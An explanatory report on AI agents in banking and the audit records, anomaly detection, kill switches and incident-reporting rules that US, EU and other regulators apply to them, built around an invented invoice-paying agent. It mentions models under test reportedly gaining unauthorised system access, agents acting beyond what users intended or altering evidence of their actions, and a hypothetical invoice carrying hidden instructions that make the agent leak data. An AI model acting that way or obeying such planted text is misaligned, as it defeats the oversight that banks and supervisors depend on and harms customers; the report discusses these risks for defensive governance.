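# AI agents in banks: audit records, anomaly detection and automatic suspension

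## What do AI agents do in banks, and why do they need their own records and stop controls?

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to choose its own steps and acts through other systems to complete a task. Banks use agents to repair payment instructions, draft credit assessments, answer clients' queries and watch for fraud. An agent that can change records or start payments can make the same mistake many times before anyone notices. The bank therefore needs records that let it reconstruct what the agent did, a way to detect problems while the agent is working, and a way to stop it quickly.

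### How an agent works

The language model in an agent produces only text, and a program around it turns some of that text into action. The bank gives the model an instruction and a list of available operations, such as "read invoice" or "create payment". The model outputs the name of an operation and the details to fill in. The program sends that request to the relevant system and returns the result to the model, which then picks the next operation. This repeats until the model signals that the task is finished or the program stops the process. Each request to another system is called a tool call. A session is everything the agent does on one task, from the instruction to the last action.

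The model never accesses the payment system directly. As long as every request goes through the surrounding program, the bank can record or block requests there.

*CEO Tan Shu Shan on how agentic AI is transforming the bank*, an interview on the website of the Singapore bank DBS, describes an agent as software that can plan and act across tools with some autonomy. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert, a senior official at FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, writes that agents complete tasks without human intervention and "without predefined rules or logic programming". That is too strong for most bank agents. Nobody sets the agent's steps in advance, but the bank decides which operations it may use and within what limits.

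Older kinds of bank software do not choose their own steps. A fixed script carries out the steps its programmers wrote, and anyone with the code can work out afterwards why it did what it did. A scoring model takes in facts, such as a borrower's income and debts, and returns a number, which changes nothing until a person or another program uses it. A chatbot returns text. It becomes an agent when it starts choosing and making tool calls to complete a task. DBS has taken this step with DBS Joy, its assistant for business customers. Joy previously answered questions, but DBS (2026) announced on 28 July that it could now complete simple banking tasks in Singapore within a single conversation.

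The code and input are enough to explain a script's result, but not an agent's, because the same instruction can lead an agent to take different steps on different days, depending on what the model reads along the way. Unless the bank records those steps as they happen, it may have no way to recover them.

### What banks use agents for

Microsoft's *The making of a frontier firm* gives one of the more detailed public accounts of an agent in bank payments, at the New York custody bank BNY. Microsoft supplies BNY with software and cloud services, so the account's performance figures deserve some caution. BNY's payments staff used to correct missing country codes, malformed addresses and garbled routing fields by hand in thousands of payments a day. The bank first tried scripted bots, which needed instructions for every screen. Upkeep took so much effort that staff "were effectively doing two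 jobs instead of one", according to Rachel Lewis, who leads AI enablement in BNY's operations.

The agent that followed has one narrow task. It reads the vendor's address on a cross-border payment and uses a mapping service to work out whether "York" means a place in the United Kingdom, South Africa or Western Australia. It then validates the country code and submits the corrected payment for a person to review. Microsoft reports that validation now takes under 30 seconds instead of five or six minutes and that open payment investigations fell by nearly 80%, but it doesn't explain how it measured either figure.

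BNY calls such systems "digital employees", each made up of several agents. BNY's *AI In the Next Phase* counted over 100 in October 2025. BNY's *Annual Report 2025* gives 134, and PYMNTS's *BNY's AI Strategy Signals a New Era of Platform Banking* gives roughly 140 for spring 2026. Each has login credentials, an employee number in the corporate directory and a human supervisor. BNY's chief executive, Robin Vince, told Axios that a digital employee with a login and an email address can "essentially operate as a human would inside the environment" (*This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"*, 2025). The annual report describes these systems as working autonomously, yet the payments agent hands its corrections to a human reviewer. "Autonomous" evidently covers a wide range of independence, so a bank's use of the word does not show how much an agent may do alone.

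DBS uses AI agents to prepare lending paperwork. WealthBriefingAsia's *DBS Keeps Agentic AI Story Bubbling* (2026) describes a set of specialised agents that handle more than 70 tasks and produce a first draft of a credit memo, the document in which bankers assess a corporate borrower. After a pilot with 150 people, DBS extended the system to about 1,500 staff. finews.asia's *DBS Rolls Out Agentic AI to 1'500 Bankers* reports that bankers then refine the draft, and that credit memos and related work can take up to 40% of a relationship manager's time. DBS aims to cut that work by at least 30%, which would free about 12% of working time for a manager who spends 40% on it. DBS has not yet reported a result.

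Employees build agents too. DBS employees created 10,000 personal agents within a few months of being able to, and nearly half of BNY's employees are building agents, according to its annual report. Most of these agents are presumably small assistants that can do little harm. But with so many, a bank cannot rely on people to remember which agents exist and what each is allowed to access.

Ruppert lists the agents that US brokerage firms are beginning to explore, with uses ranging from software development and fraud detection to trade surveillance and trade execution. He describes the industry as being in "early practical deployment". Firms run all of these agents for themselves. Outsiders also send agents into customers' accounts, and major US banks now detect and delete those, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Crack Down on Unauthorized AI Agents Operating Inside Customer Accounts* (2026).

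### An agent that pays invoices

This example uses an invented AI agent in the accounts department of an invented European bank. The agent reads suppliers' invoices, checks and updates supplier records, and creates payments of up to €10,000 each and €50,000 a day in total. No person approves individual payments within those limits. All figures about this agent are illustrative.

One morning a clerk tells the agent to pay the invoices that have just come in. For one of them the agent makes four tool calls:

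| Tool call | What comes back |
|---|---|
| Read the invoice | €9,400 due to a known supplier, with a bank account number at the foot |
| Look up the supplier record | The record holds a different account number |
| Update the supplier record | The new number replaces the old one |
| Create the payment | The payment system accepts €9,400 to the new account |

An ordinary application log in the payment system would record this in one line, with the time, the agent's account, the supplier, the amount and the word "accepted". Everything in that line is in order, since the account has the right to create payments, the amount is below the limit and the supplier exists. The supplier database may hold another line showing that the same account changed a field a few seconds earlier.

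Those lines fit two different explanations. The supplier may have moved to another bank and told the clerk the week before, or a fraudster may have sent a copy of a genuine invoice with his own account number on it, which the agent treated as a correction. An investigator who has only the two logs cannot tell which happened, because neither system stored who instructed the agent, which document it read before changing the record, or why it chose the invoice's number over the one on file.

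According to Ruppert, agents may act beyond what the user intended, and a chain of many steps can be hard to trace or explain afterwards. Michael Harding, the founder of Foundation.Ventures, makes a similar point about bank payments in general in Khaleej Times' *AI cyberattacks threaten global banking networks with unprecedented fraud* (2026). He says a bank needs to know who authorised a payment, what they authorised and whether someone tampered with the instruction, and that "a successful login cannot answer all those questions". An agent with its own login is at least identified in the log, whereas the invoice agent would be recorded as the clerk if it used the clerk's login.

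The same morning also shows why the bank needs to be able to stop an agent quickly. In *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, an opinion piece in American Banker, Galletti (2026) argues that an agent can create a weakness by taking an unexpected step towards its goal. Such a step may be hard to spot in real time, and the damage can compound if the agent carries on. The invoice agent has stayed within its payment limits throughout. If it kept accepting false account numbers, it could still send out €50,000 a day within those limits (five payments of the maximum size), or €250,000 in a five-day week. The altered supplier record would also misdirect any payment a human clerk made to the same supplier. Stopping the agent would not repair that record, so the bank also has to be able to find and reverse what the agent has already changed.

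### US banks tighten control over their own agents

Several large and mid-sized US banks were working on these weaknesses in late 2026, according to a Reuters story of 23 November that ran in Business Standard as *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026). The work was prompted by an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI models under test gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. Several banks then set up internal teams to check whether their own systems had similar weaknesses.

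The story rests almost entirely on unnamed people in banking and industry, and some of its details have more support than others. Four sources told Reuters that banks are limiting what internal agents can access and improving their ability to detect and stop harmful activity. Four also described reviews of kill switches, which US supervisors also have questions about. A kill switch, manual or automatic, suspends an agent or shuts it down permanently. The banks want theirs to disconnect a faulty or compromised agent from other systems and identify any processes it has started. Two sources mentioned tighter restrictions on agents' credentials.

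The following details each come from one person. Banks are limiting how long an agent can keep working and how much work it can do. They are testing backup processes for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews, because shutting down an agent can interrupt its work. They also need to record which systems an agent accessed, what it did and whether a person approved it. The invoice agent's two log lines show what it did and only some of what it accessed, and they don't show whether a person approved it.

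Banks are also moving passwords, activity records and security controls further out of agents' reach, so that an agent cannot alter the evidence of its own actions. Three sources said some of these access controls already existed and that banks had since tested, reinforced or extended them.

One source concluded that written instructions alone may not prevent an agent from taking unwanted actions. So if the invoice agent must never pay more than, for example, €10,000, the payment system or a gate in front of it has to block larger payments. Naresh Raheja, a former official of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (a US federal bank supervisor) and one of the few people named in the story, told Reuters that agents can behave after deployment in ways that testing did not reveal. He said banks are therefore putting more weight on monitoring agents in use.

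The sources knew of no bank affected by such an incident, according to the Hindustan Times edition, *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents*. No failure of a bank's own agent appears to have become public in the two weeks that followed. On 5 December, Khaleej Times listed recent attacks on financial firms, including one four days earlier on the French bank BRED that exposed customers' personal data and account numbers, but it attributed none of them to an agent run by the victim. The lack of reported failures is weak evidence of safety, since a bank may not publicise an internal fault, and a bank with poor records might not recognise one. For now, the case for special controls rests on incidents at technology firms and on what agents can do, rather than on losses at banks.

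### From record to restart

The controls apply in the order an incident unfolds: record, check, score, suspend, review. While the invoice agent works, the bank stores an audit record of each event in the session. These records, in order, form the audit trail. Before a tool call takes effect, a program can check it against written rules. A policy breach is an attempted or completed action that a written, machine-checkable rule forbids, such as an attempt by the agent to pay €12,000.

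The payment of €9,400 breaks no such rule, unless the bank has written one about new account numbers. To catch it, the bank needs an anomaly score, a number that measures how unusual a session or action is compared with normal behaviour. When the score reaches a threshold the bank set in advance, it triggers a response, which may be an alert to a member of staff or the agent's suspension, a reversible stop pending review. The bank combines suspension with isolation, which cuts the agent off from credentials, systems, data and other agents, and with a fallback process that keeps paying suppliers while the agent is stopped. A person then reads the audit trail, establishes which of the two histories behind the €9,400 payment is true, and decides whether the agent may start again.

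## What do US rules require banks to record, stop and report?

No federal rule appears to explicitly require a US bank to record an AI agent's tool calls, fit the agent with a kill switch or report its suspension. The binding duties come from older laws that cover the agent's activities, such as moving money, handling customers' data or sending orders to a stock exchange. Regulators have also issued non-binding guidance, and bank examiners have been asking about kill switches since at least June 2026.

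The rules that apply depend on the type of firm. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, while the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) share supervision of most other banks with the states. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and FINRA oversee broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. A large banking group usually contains both banks and broker-dealers, so two of its agents may work under different rules.

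### The guidance on models leaves agents out

On 17 April 2026, the three banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on models, the statistical tools a bank uses to estimate such things as a borrower's chance of default. A footnote in the new version, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026), excludes generative and agentic AI because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of controls for such systems.

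The guidance sets no binding standard, even for the models that remain in scope. The agencies write that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", although they may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices, that result from managing model risk poorly. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) carries the same guidance and goes to all national banks, federal savings associations and federal branches and agencies of foreign banks.

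SR 26-2 may cover a statistical tool that monitors an agent, even though it excludes the agent itself. The guidance defines a model as a complex method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates, and it excludes deterministic, rule-based software. A statistical anomaly score for the invoice agent's sessions could meet that definition. A large US bank would then have reason to validate the detector before first use, compare its scores with actual outcomes and watch for deterioration. A rule that blocks payments above €10,000 would fall outside the guidance, and so would a detector built on a language model. These are inferences from the definition, and the agencies have not stated them explicitly.

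The agencies did promise to look at the gap. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) describes their plan to issue a request for information on model risk management and banks' use of AI in the "near future". Such a request collects comments and imposes no requirements. It was still only a plan on 9 July, when *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consultancy CRA, discussed it. There is no clear sign that the agencies have issued it since, so only its general subject is known, which includes generative and agentic systems.

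The FDIC is separately seeking comments on how it examines banks' information technology, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*. The agency names agentic AI among the technologies changing the threats. Among other things, it asks how examiners can tell unsafe adoption of a new tool from properly controlled experimentation. That question matters to a bank testing an agent, but the request covers IT examinations as a whole.

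### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC has since filled part of the gap for the banks it supervises. Its bulletin of 4 November, *Super Intelligence* (2026), gives examiners a framework for evaluating banks' use of AI, which the federal government now calls "super intelligence". Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) describes it as the first AI-specific framework from a federal bank regulator. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes that state supervisors had published one for their own examiners in September.

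In its framework, the OCC (2026) suggests classifying a system by the consequences of its failure, how much agency the bank has given it and how closely people oversee it, more than by its technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026) reproduces the four illustrative risk tiers:

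| Tier | Typical system | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1, critical | Acts directly, wholly or partly on its own, with high impact and little chance of reversal | Autonomous payment agent, release of fraud holds |
| 2, high | Acts directly or weighs heavily in a decision, while a person monitors | AI-assisted underwriting, handling of money-laundering alerts |
| 3, moderate | Supports a decision that a person must approve | Summaries of documents for credit memos |
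| 4, low | Takes no direct action and sees no customer or financial data | Internal productivity tools |

At a national bank, the invoice agent would fall into Tier 1 because it pays suppliers without anyone's approval. BNY's address-correcting agent looks closer to Tier 3 because a person reviews each correction, although the sensitivity of payment data could move it to a higher tier.

Under the OCC's supervisory framework, before an agent runs, a bank may record its purpose, who may invoke it, which data and systems it may use, which actions it may take, and which circumstances call for human review or suspension, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* adds that, once the agent is running, the considerations include records sufficient to reconstruct its significant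 actions.

Records of an agent's permissions and logs of its actions are most useful together. Crowell & Moring quotes the OCC's view that activity outside the approved purpose may count as a control failure "even when the resulting output or action appears reasonable", and advises banks to consider whether they can compare their logs with the permitted scope. Suppose the invoice agent had permission to read supplier records but not to change them. Changing the supplier's account number could then count as a control failure even if the supplier really had moved to another bank. An examiner could establish that only if the bank had kept both the written permission and a record of the change.

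The framework does not create new rules that require banks to do any of this. Steptoe notes that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, and Mayer Brown points to its permissive wording, which describes what a bank "may" document or "could" consider.

Examiners' power to make banks correct weaknesses has also narrowed. Their usual formal criticism is a "matter requiring attention", which the bank has to correct. Since 2 November 2026, the OCC and the FDIC have reserved these findings for violations of banking or related law and for imprudent practices that meet a test of material financial risk. Crowell & Moring concludes that departing from the framework is not enough by itself, though an examiner need not always wait for a loss. At a large bank, a missing kill switch might well fail the test if the agent can spend €50,000 a day, but might meet it if the agent releases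 fraud holds for millions of customers. FedScoop reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has asked the agencies to rescind recent limits on examiners' enforcement powers because she thinks the limits leave banks more vulnerable to cyber threats.

### What a bank must keep on record

The Treasury's rules under the Bank Secrecy Act require a bank that sends a wire transfer of $3,000 or more to keep the sender's name and address, the amount, the date, the payment instructions and the identity of the recipient's bank. The bank must also keep the recipient's name, address and account number if it received them with the order. These requirements don't cover payments through an automated clearing house, a type of batch network that carries many payments to suppliers.

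If the invoice agent worked for a US bank and sent the €9,400 by wire, this record would include the recipient's account number. Like the bank's two application logs, it would not show whether the supplier had changed banks or a fraudster had sent the invoice.

Two sets of interagency standards apply more directly to the agent's behaviour. One set, the safety and soundness standards, calls for internal controls and information systems that suit the bank's size and activities, including clear lines of authority and adequate procedures to safeguard assets. These standards are broad enough to cover any agent that can spend the bank's money. If a bank falls short, its regulator can demand a plan to correct the problem and enforce that plan. But the standards do not list the events a bank must log, so the bank decides what its audit records contain.

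The information security standards that the agencies issued under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 are more specific. They require a bank to have a written security programme, consider a list of measures and adopt those that suit it. The list includes access controls, separation of duties, monitoring for attacks and intrusions, and a plan for responding to unauthorised access. The standards protect information about people who use the bank for personal, family or household purposes. They therefore cover an agent that reads mortgage files, but the invoice agent, which deals with corporate suppliers, may never handle such information.

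A bank must also secure any customer information in its logs, such as applicants' incomes copied from a mortgage agent's prompts. Morrison Foerster lists prompts, outputs and logs among the new data that the OCC's framework brings into data governance. A bank therefore has a legal reason to leave sensitive details out of an audit record when a reference to the original document would be enough.

Banks' existing duties apply in full when they use an agent. For example, Crowell & Moring says that errors in handling money-laundering alerts may breach the Bank Secrecy Act whether a person or a program made them. When a payment agent acts for a consumer, records of access and instructions can help settle whether the customer authorised a disputed transfer.

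### Do prompts and tool calls count as broker-dealer records?

Broker-dealers work under much more detailed rules. SEC Rule 17a-3 lists the records they must make, and Rule 17a-4 sets out how long and in what form they must keep them. Since the SEC amended Rule 17a-4 in 2022, a firm that stores these records electronically can either keep them in a form that nobody can rewrite or erase, or use a system that permits changes but maintains a complete, time-stamped audit trail.

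That audit trail must show every modification and deletion, when each creation, change or deletion occurred and, where applicable, the individual responsible. It must also include any other information needed to authenticate the record and re-create the original. "Audit trail" here means the history of a stored record, although elsewhere in this field it means the ordered account of an agent's session. A firm could therefore meet the SEC's storage requirement for a record of an order without knowing why its agent placed the order.

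The rule's reference to an "individual" fits agents poorly, because when an agent amends a stored record, there may be no individual who made the change. The rule does not expressly cover this case. It would be sensible to log both the agent's identity and the person who gave it the task, and the requirement for any other information needed for authenticity arguably supports this.

The storage rule applies only to records that the firm has to keep in the first place. Neither rule has a category for prompts or tool calls, so the answer depends on what each one contains:

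| Item in an agent's session | Required record? |
|---|---|
| An order that the agent sends, changes or cancels | Yes. Rule 17a-3 requires an order record with the terms, the account and the times |
| A message about the firm's business that the agent sends to a customer | Yes. Rule 17a-4 covers business communications |
| An employee's prompt | Unsettled, unless the prompt itself contains something the firm must record, such as a customer's order |
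| A tool call that only reads internal data | Probably not by itself |

Neither the SEC nor FINRA appears to have settled whether firms must keep the prompts that employees give to AI agents. Rule 17a-4 covers communications that the firm sends or receives "relating to its business as such", including internal ones. A written instruction to an agent to rebalance a client's portfolio is arguably an internal business communication, as it would be if the employee had sent it to a junior colleague. But an instruction to software has no human recipient, and it would be strange if every search or spreadsheet command counted as a communication. A cautious firm would keep prompts that lead to an order or a customer message, since it may later need them to explain a record that it is certainly required to keep.

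FINRA's 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, suggests measures beyond the storage rule. For generative AI, it mentions logs of prompts and outputs and records of which model version the firm used and when. For agents, it suggests that firms consider how to track actions and decisions, monitor access to systems and data, and restrict what the agent may do. FINRA presents the report as information for its member firms, and the report creates no new duties, so the suggestion to log prompts is not evidence that the SEC's rules already require it. The suggestion still matters somewhat, because broker-dealers must supervise their business whatever technology they use, and a firm that cannot reconstruct an agent's actions will struggle to show that it supervised them.

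### Powers to stop an agent

Broker-dealers also have the clearest binding duty to block orders automatically. SEC Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, applies to those that trade directly on an exchange or alternative trading system, or give others access to one. Their systems must reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, and orders that look erroneous because of their price or size or because they duplicate earlier ones. The firm must have direct and exclusive control over these checks, with limited exceptions, and must review their effectiveness at least once a year. The SEC first enforced the rule against Knight Capital, whose faulty trading software sent a large number of unintended orders in 2012.

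An agent that trades must therefore send its orders through checks that it cannot bypass before they reach the market. But the rule applies only to orders, and does not require the firm to suspend the agent that sent them, revoke its credentials or stop its other work. An agent can keep making poor trades as long as they stay within every limit. No equivalent rule covers a bank's ordinary payments, so the invoice agent's daily limit is one that its bank chose to impose.

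The OCC's framework mentions kill switches but does not require them. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) lists them alongside rate limits, circuit breakers (automatic cut-offs triggered when activity passes a set limit), the narrowest workable permissions and tested fallback processes. Morrison Foerster adds that, for more consequential or autonomous uses, a bank may document and test how it would contain and suspend a system and keep the business going. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) says the switches are for agents that act incorrectly. Conventional outage monitoring would miss such an agent because it is technically running normally.

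Examiners had raised the subject before the OCC published anything. Three unnamed sources told Reuters, in a story of 12 June that CNA ran as *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were questioning banks during routine examinations. The regulators asked where banks used AI in higher-risk work such as lending and sanctions screening, whether they had kill switches and what they would do if a system failed. The sources said the regulators were gathering information and were not yet prescriptive.

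By October, the regulators' questions had become more specific. Another Reuters story, which Khaleej Times published on 13 October as *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), added the FDIC to the agencies asking them. The regulators wanted to know what limits banks placed on agents, who monitored and approved the agents' actions, whether the bank could track and audit their decisions, and how it could shut them down. Six people contributed to the story, but only two described these questions, and all three agencies declined to comment. Crowell & Moring later mentioned the October inquiries but cited Reuters, so its account isn't independent confirmation. The OCC's framework, issued three weeks later, is better support because it covers much the same topics under the agency's own name.

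It is unknown how many banks could give a good answer. In a survey of 230 bankers by Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software and services, 34% chose kill switches as their least prepared area and 38% chose regulatory reporting. More than half of the combined 72% chose reporting, so that total is not the share of banks without a kill switch. Even the 34% is not that share, because a bank can have a working switch and still consider it the weakest part of its preparations, while a banker whose employer has no switch may worry more about reporting. The survey also counted bankers rather than banks. It shows that many of them feel unready to stop an agent or report on one, but it gives neither a minimum nor a maximum for the number of banks that lack the means to do so.

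### Does a suspension start the 36-hour clock?

The computer-security incident notification rule sets the main deadline for telling a regulator about a technical failure. Since 2022, it has required banking organisations supervised by the OCC, the Federal Reserve or the FDIC to notify their main federal regulator as soon as possible, and no later than 36 hours after determining that a "notification incident" has occurred.

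An event has to pass two tests to qualify. It must have caused actual harm to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system or of the information in it. It must also have materially disrupted the bank, or be reasonably likely to do so, in one of three ways:

- The bank cannot carry out its operations or serve a material portion of its customers in the ordinary course of business.
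- A business line suffers whose failure would cost the bank a material amount of revenue, profit or franchise value.
- Operations suffer whose failure would threaten the financial stability of the United States.

This example again assumes that the invoice agent works for a US bank. If a fraudster's invoice led it to overwrite a genuine account number, the false entry plausibly counts as harm to the integrity of information, but the case fails the second test. The bank suspends the agent, clerks take over, and a few suppliers receive their money late. No material portion of the customers notices, and no important business line is at risk. Even a week of false payments at the agent's illustrative limit, €250,000 in all, would probably not change the answer at a bank of any size, because the rule depends on disruption to the bank and its business lines.

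By contrast, suppose an attacker corrupts an agent that releases fraud holds on card payments. The bank suspends the agent, but no fallback process can handle the volume, so a large share of customers cannot use their cards. The corruption meets the first test and the blocked cards meet the second, so the bank must report the incident. Suspending the agent contained the attack but also caused most of the disruption. A tested fallback process would protect customers and might also keep the incident below the reporting threshold.

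The rule is less clear about false alarms, where a bank suspends an agent that was working properly because its anomaly score was wrong. The rule does not require an attack, and a system that the bank has switched off is still unavailable, but whether that counts as harm to availability is open to argument. The bank would probably decide whether to report the incident based on the size of the disruption.

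The notification period starts when the bank determines that a reportable incident has occurred, which may be well after the agent's first wrong action. If the audit trail lacks detail, the bank may need days to work out which records the agent changed and how many customers that affects. The same rule requires companies that provide certain services to banks to tell affected banks as soon as possible about an incident that has materially disrupted those services, or is reasonably likely to, for four hours or more. Whether this requirement covers a supplier of language models depends on the services it performs for the bank.

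Other notices have their own triggers, and Morrison Foerster points out that laws, regulations and contracts may all require them for AI systems. For instance, if a fraudster changed the account number, the bank may have to file a suspicious activity report, normally within 30 days of detecting the facts. That duty depends on the suspected crime and the amount involved, so it can apply even if suspending the agent disrupted nothing.

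## What do European, Asian and international rules require?

EU rules already require banks to log system activity, contain faulty systems and report major incidents within hours. These duties cover AI agents as they do any other software. Further duties for high-risk AI start in December 2027 but will apply to only a few of a bank's agents. The United Kingdom and Singapore still rely mainly on general rules, although Singapore, like India, has proposed guidance written for models or AI. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, has added voluntary practices.

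### Few bank agents are high-risk under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) applies its rules on logs, human control and incident reports to "high-risk" systems. It classifies a system mainly by its intended use, so the same language model can power both a high-risk agent and one that is not high-risk. For banks, the most important high-risk uses listed in Annex III are judging individuals' creditworthiness and making decisions about job applicants and staff.

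| Agent | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Assesses a person's mortgage application | Yes | Annex III lists the creditworthiness of natural persons |
| Ranks job applicants | Yes | Annex III lists recruitment |
| Drafts a credit memo on a company | No | The borrower is not a natural person (a sole trader would be) |
| Looks for fraud in card payments | No | The credit entry excludes the detection of financial fraud |
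| Pays suppliers' invoices | No | No entry covers it |

The invoice agent belongs in the OCC's top risk tier, but under the AI Act its independence and its spending limits make no difference.

The Act exempts some systems on the list that pose no significant risk, for example because they only prepare material for a human assessment. A bank might claim this exemption for an agent that sorts a mortgage applicant's payslips. But the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, and an agent that uses personal data to evaluate an applicant's finances is almost certainly profiling that person.

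According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect in July 2026 moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including consumer credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. Many guides still give 2 August 2026 as the start date.

The Act also exempts high-risk systems already in service when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A bank that launches a credit agent in mid-2027 might therefore avoid the duties for a time, but replacing the agent's language model could well count as a significant change.

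### What the AI Act requires for a credit agent

The Act divides most duties between the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and puts it into service under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. A bank that builds its own mortgage agent on a purchased language model would normally be both.

Article 12 requires the agent to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help to identify dangerous situations and substantial modifications, and to monitor the agent after its release and in daily use. For credit agents, the Act does not specify which events to log. A log of only the final credit score would hardly serve these purposes, because it would not show whether the agent had read the wrong applicant's payslips.

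Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, and Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Both articles require financial institutions to keep these logs as part of the documentation they already maintain under financial services law. Article 26 also treats a bank as having met its general duty to monitor the agent if the bank follows that law's governance rules.

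Under Article 14, the provider must design the agent so that the people overseeing it can intervene or interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The agent must then halt in a safe state. The article does not require the stop to be automatic, so a bank could comply without linking the stop to an anomaly score.

Unlike Article 14, Article 26 requires the bank to suspend use of the agent if it has reason to believe that using it as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The bank must also inform the provider and the responsible authority without undue delay. For an agent directly connected with financial services, that authority is normally the bank's financial supervisor.

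Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of them. The deadline is shorter for deaths and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents also include serious harm to property and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. If the mortgage agent systematically gave lower scores to applicants of one ethnic origin, that could be a serious incident even if the agent had never gone offline.

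Under Article 73 of the AI Act, providers that already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU law must report only breaches of fundamental rights for Annex III systems. DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, seems likely to count as equivalent. If so, a bank would report the discriminatory scores under the AI Act and a major outage of the same agent under DORA.

### DORA already covers every bank agent

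The Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA (Regulation 2022/2554), has applied to banks and most other financial firms in the EU since 17 January 2025. It covers information and communication technology risks in general and has no separate rules for AI agents, so the invoice agent falls under it like any other program the bank runs.

Delegated Regulation 2024/1774, which contains DORA's logging standard, requires banks to log events related to access control and identity management, changes to systems, system operations, capacity and network traffic. Banks must also protect the logs against tampering and deletion, detect failures of the logging system and synchronise their systems' clocks to a reliable source.

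The standard requires logs detailed enough to detect anomalous activity effectively, though it does not mention instructions to an agent or the documents the agent reads. The two log lines about the €9,400 payment contain little to help anyone recognise a fraud, so a supervisor could reasonably conclude that they are not detailed enough for an agent that pays without approval.

DORA also comes close to requiring isolation. Banks must design their network connections so that they can sever them instantly or segment the network to keep problems from spreading. They also need alert thresholds that trigger incident response, and plans to contain the damage. But these rules apply to networks and systems, so a bank could meet them without being able to revoke one agent's credentials while its other systems keep running.

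### When must a bank report a suspended agent under DORA?

A bank must report an incident if it is "major" under the criteria in Delegated Regulation 2024/1772, so suspending an agent does not by itself create a duty to report. A major incident must, among other things, have affected critical services. This means that it affected systems supporting a critical or important function, affected a financial service that requires authorisation or is supervised, or involved successful malicious and unauthorised access to the bank's systems.

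An incident that passes that test is major if it involves malicious access that may lead to data losses, or if it meets at least two of six thresholds. The table applies the thresholds to two illustrative cases. In the first, the invoice agent sends payments to false account numbers for five days and loses €250,000. In the second, a faulty update forces the bank to suspend an agent that releases fraud holds, and 15% of its card customers cannot make payments for five hours.

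| Threshold | Invoice agent | Fraud-hold agent |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of the service's clients or 100,000 clients, or certain shares of counterparties or transactions | Not met | Met |
| More than 24 hours in duration, or more than two hours of downtime in a system supporting a critical function | Met | Met |
| Impact in two or more EU countries | Not met | Not met |
| Harm to data that impairs business objectives or legal compliance | Doubtful | Not met |
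| Reputational damage, such as media coverage or repeated complaints | Not met | Probably met |
| Costs and losses above €100,000 | Met | Unknown |

The invoice agent meets two thresholds, but paying the bank's own suppliers is not a supervised financial service and is probably not a critical function. The bank therefore would not have to report the incident, even though it lost €250,000, but it would still have to record it internally. The fraud-hold agent supports card payments, which are a supervised service, so its suspension is part of a major incident.

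The answer for the invoice agent could change if the fraudster had hidden instructions in the invoice that made the agent send him internal data. He would have used the agent's access without logging in to anything. The criteria do not address this. If it counts as malicious and unauthorised access, the incident is major regardless of the amount lost.

Delegated Regulation 2025/301 sets the deadlines for reporting major incidents. The bank must send the first notice within four hours of classifying the incident as major and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. If it classifies the incident after those 24 hours, it has four hours from the classification. An intermediate report is due within 72 hours of the first notice, and a final report within a month of the intermediate one.

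Suppose the bank suspends the fraud-hold agent at 9:00 on a Tuesday, learns at the same time that card payments are failing, and classifies the incident as major at 13:00. Its first notice is due by 17:00. If it files at 17:00, the intermediate report is due by 17:00 on Friday. The US 36-hour rule has no such final deadline counted from when the bank learns of the incident. An EU bank with a poor audit trail therefore has less time than a US bank to work out what its agent did.

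False alarms are hard to classify under DORA too. An "ICT-related incident" has to compromise the security of the bank's systems, and a detector that suspends an agent that is working properly may not do that. For payment services, though, DORA also covers unplanned events that harm availability without compromising security, so a false alarm that blocks customers' card payments could be reportable. Incidents that happen at least twice in six months with the same apparent cause also count as one major incident if together they meet the criteria.

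### Trading agents need a kill function

The EU's most specific stop rules apply to algorithmic trading. MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities markets, defines this as trading in which a computer program decides aspects of an order such as its timing, price or quantity, with little or no human intervention. An agent that makes those decisions would meet this definition. Delegated Regulation 2017/589 has set detailed standards for such trading since January 2018, long before banks had agents built on language models.

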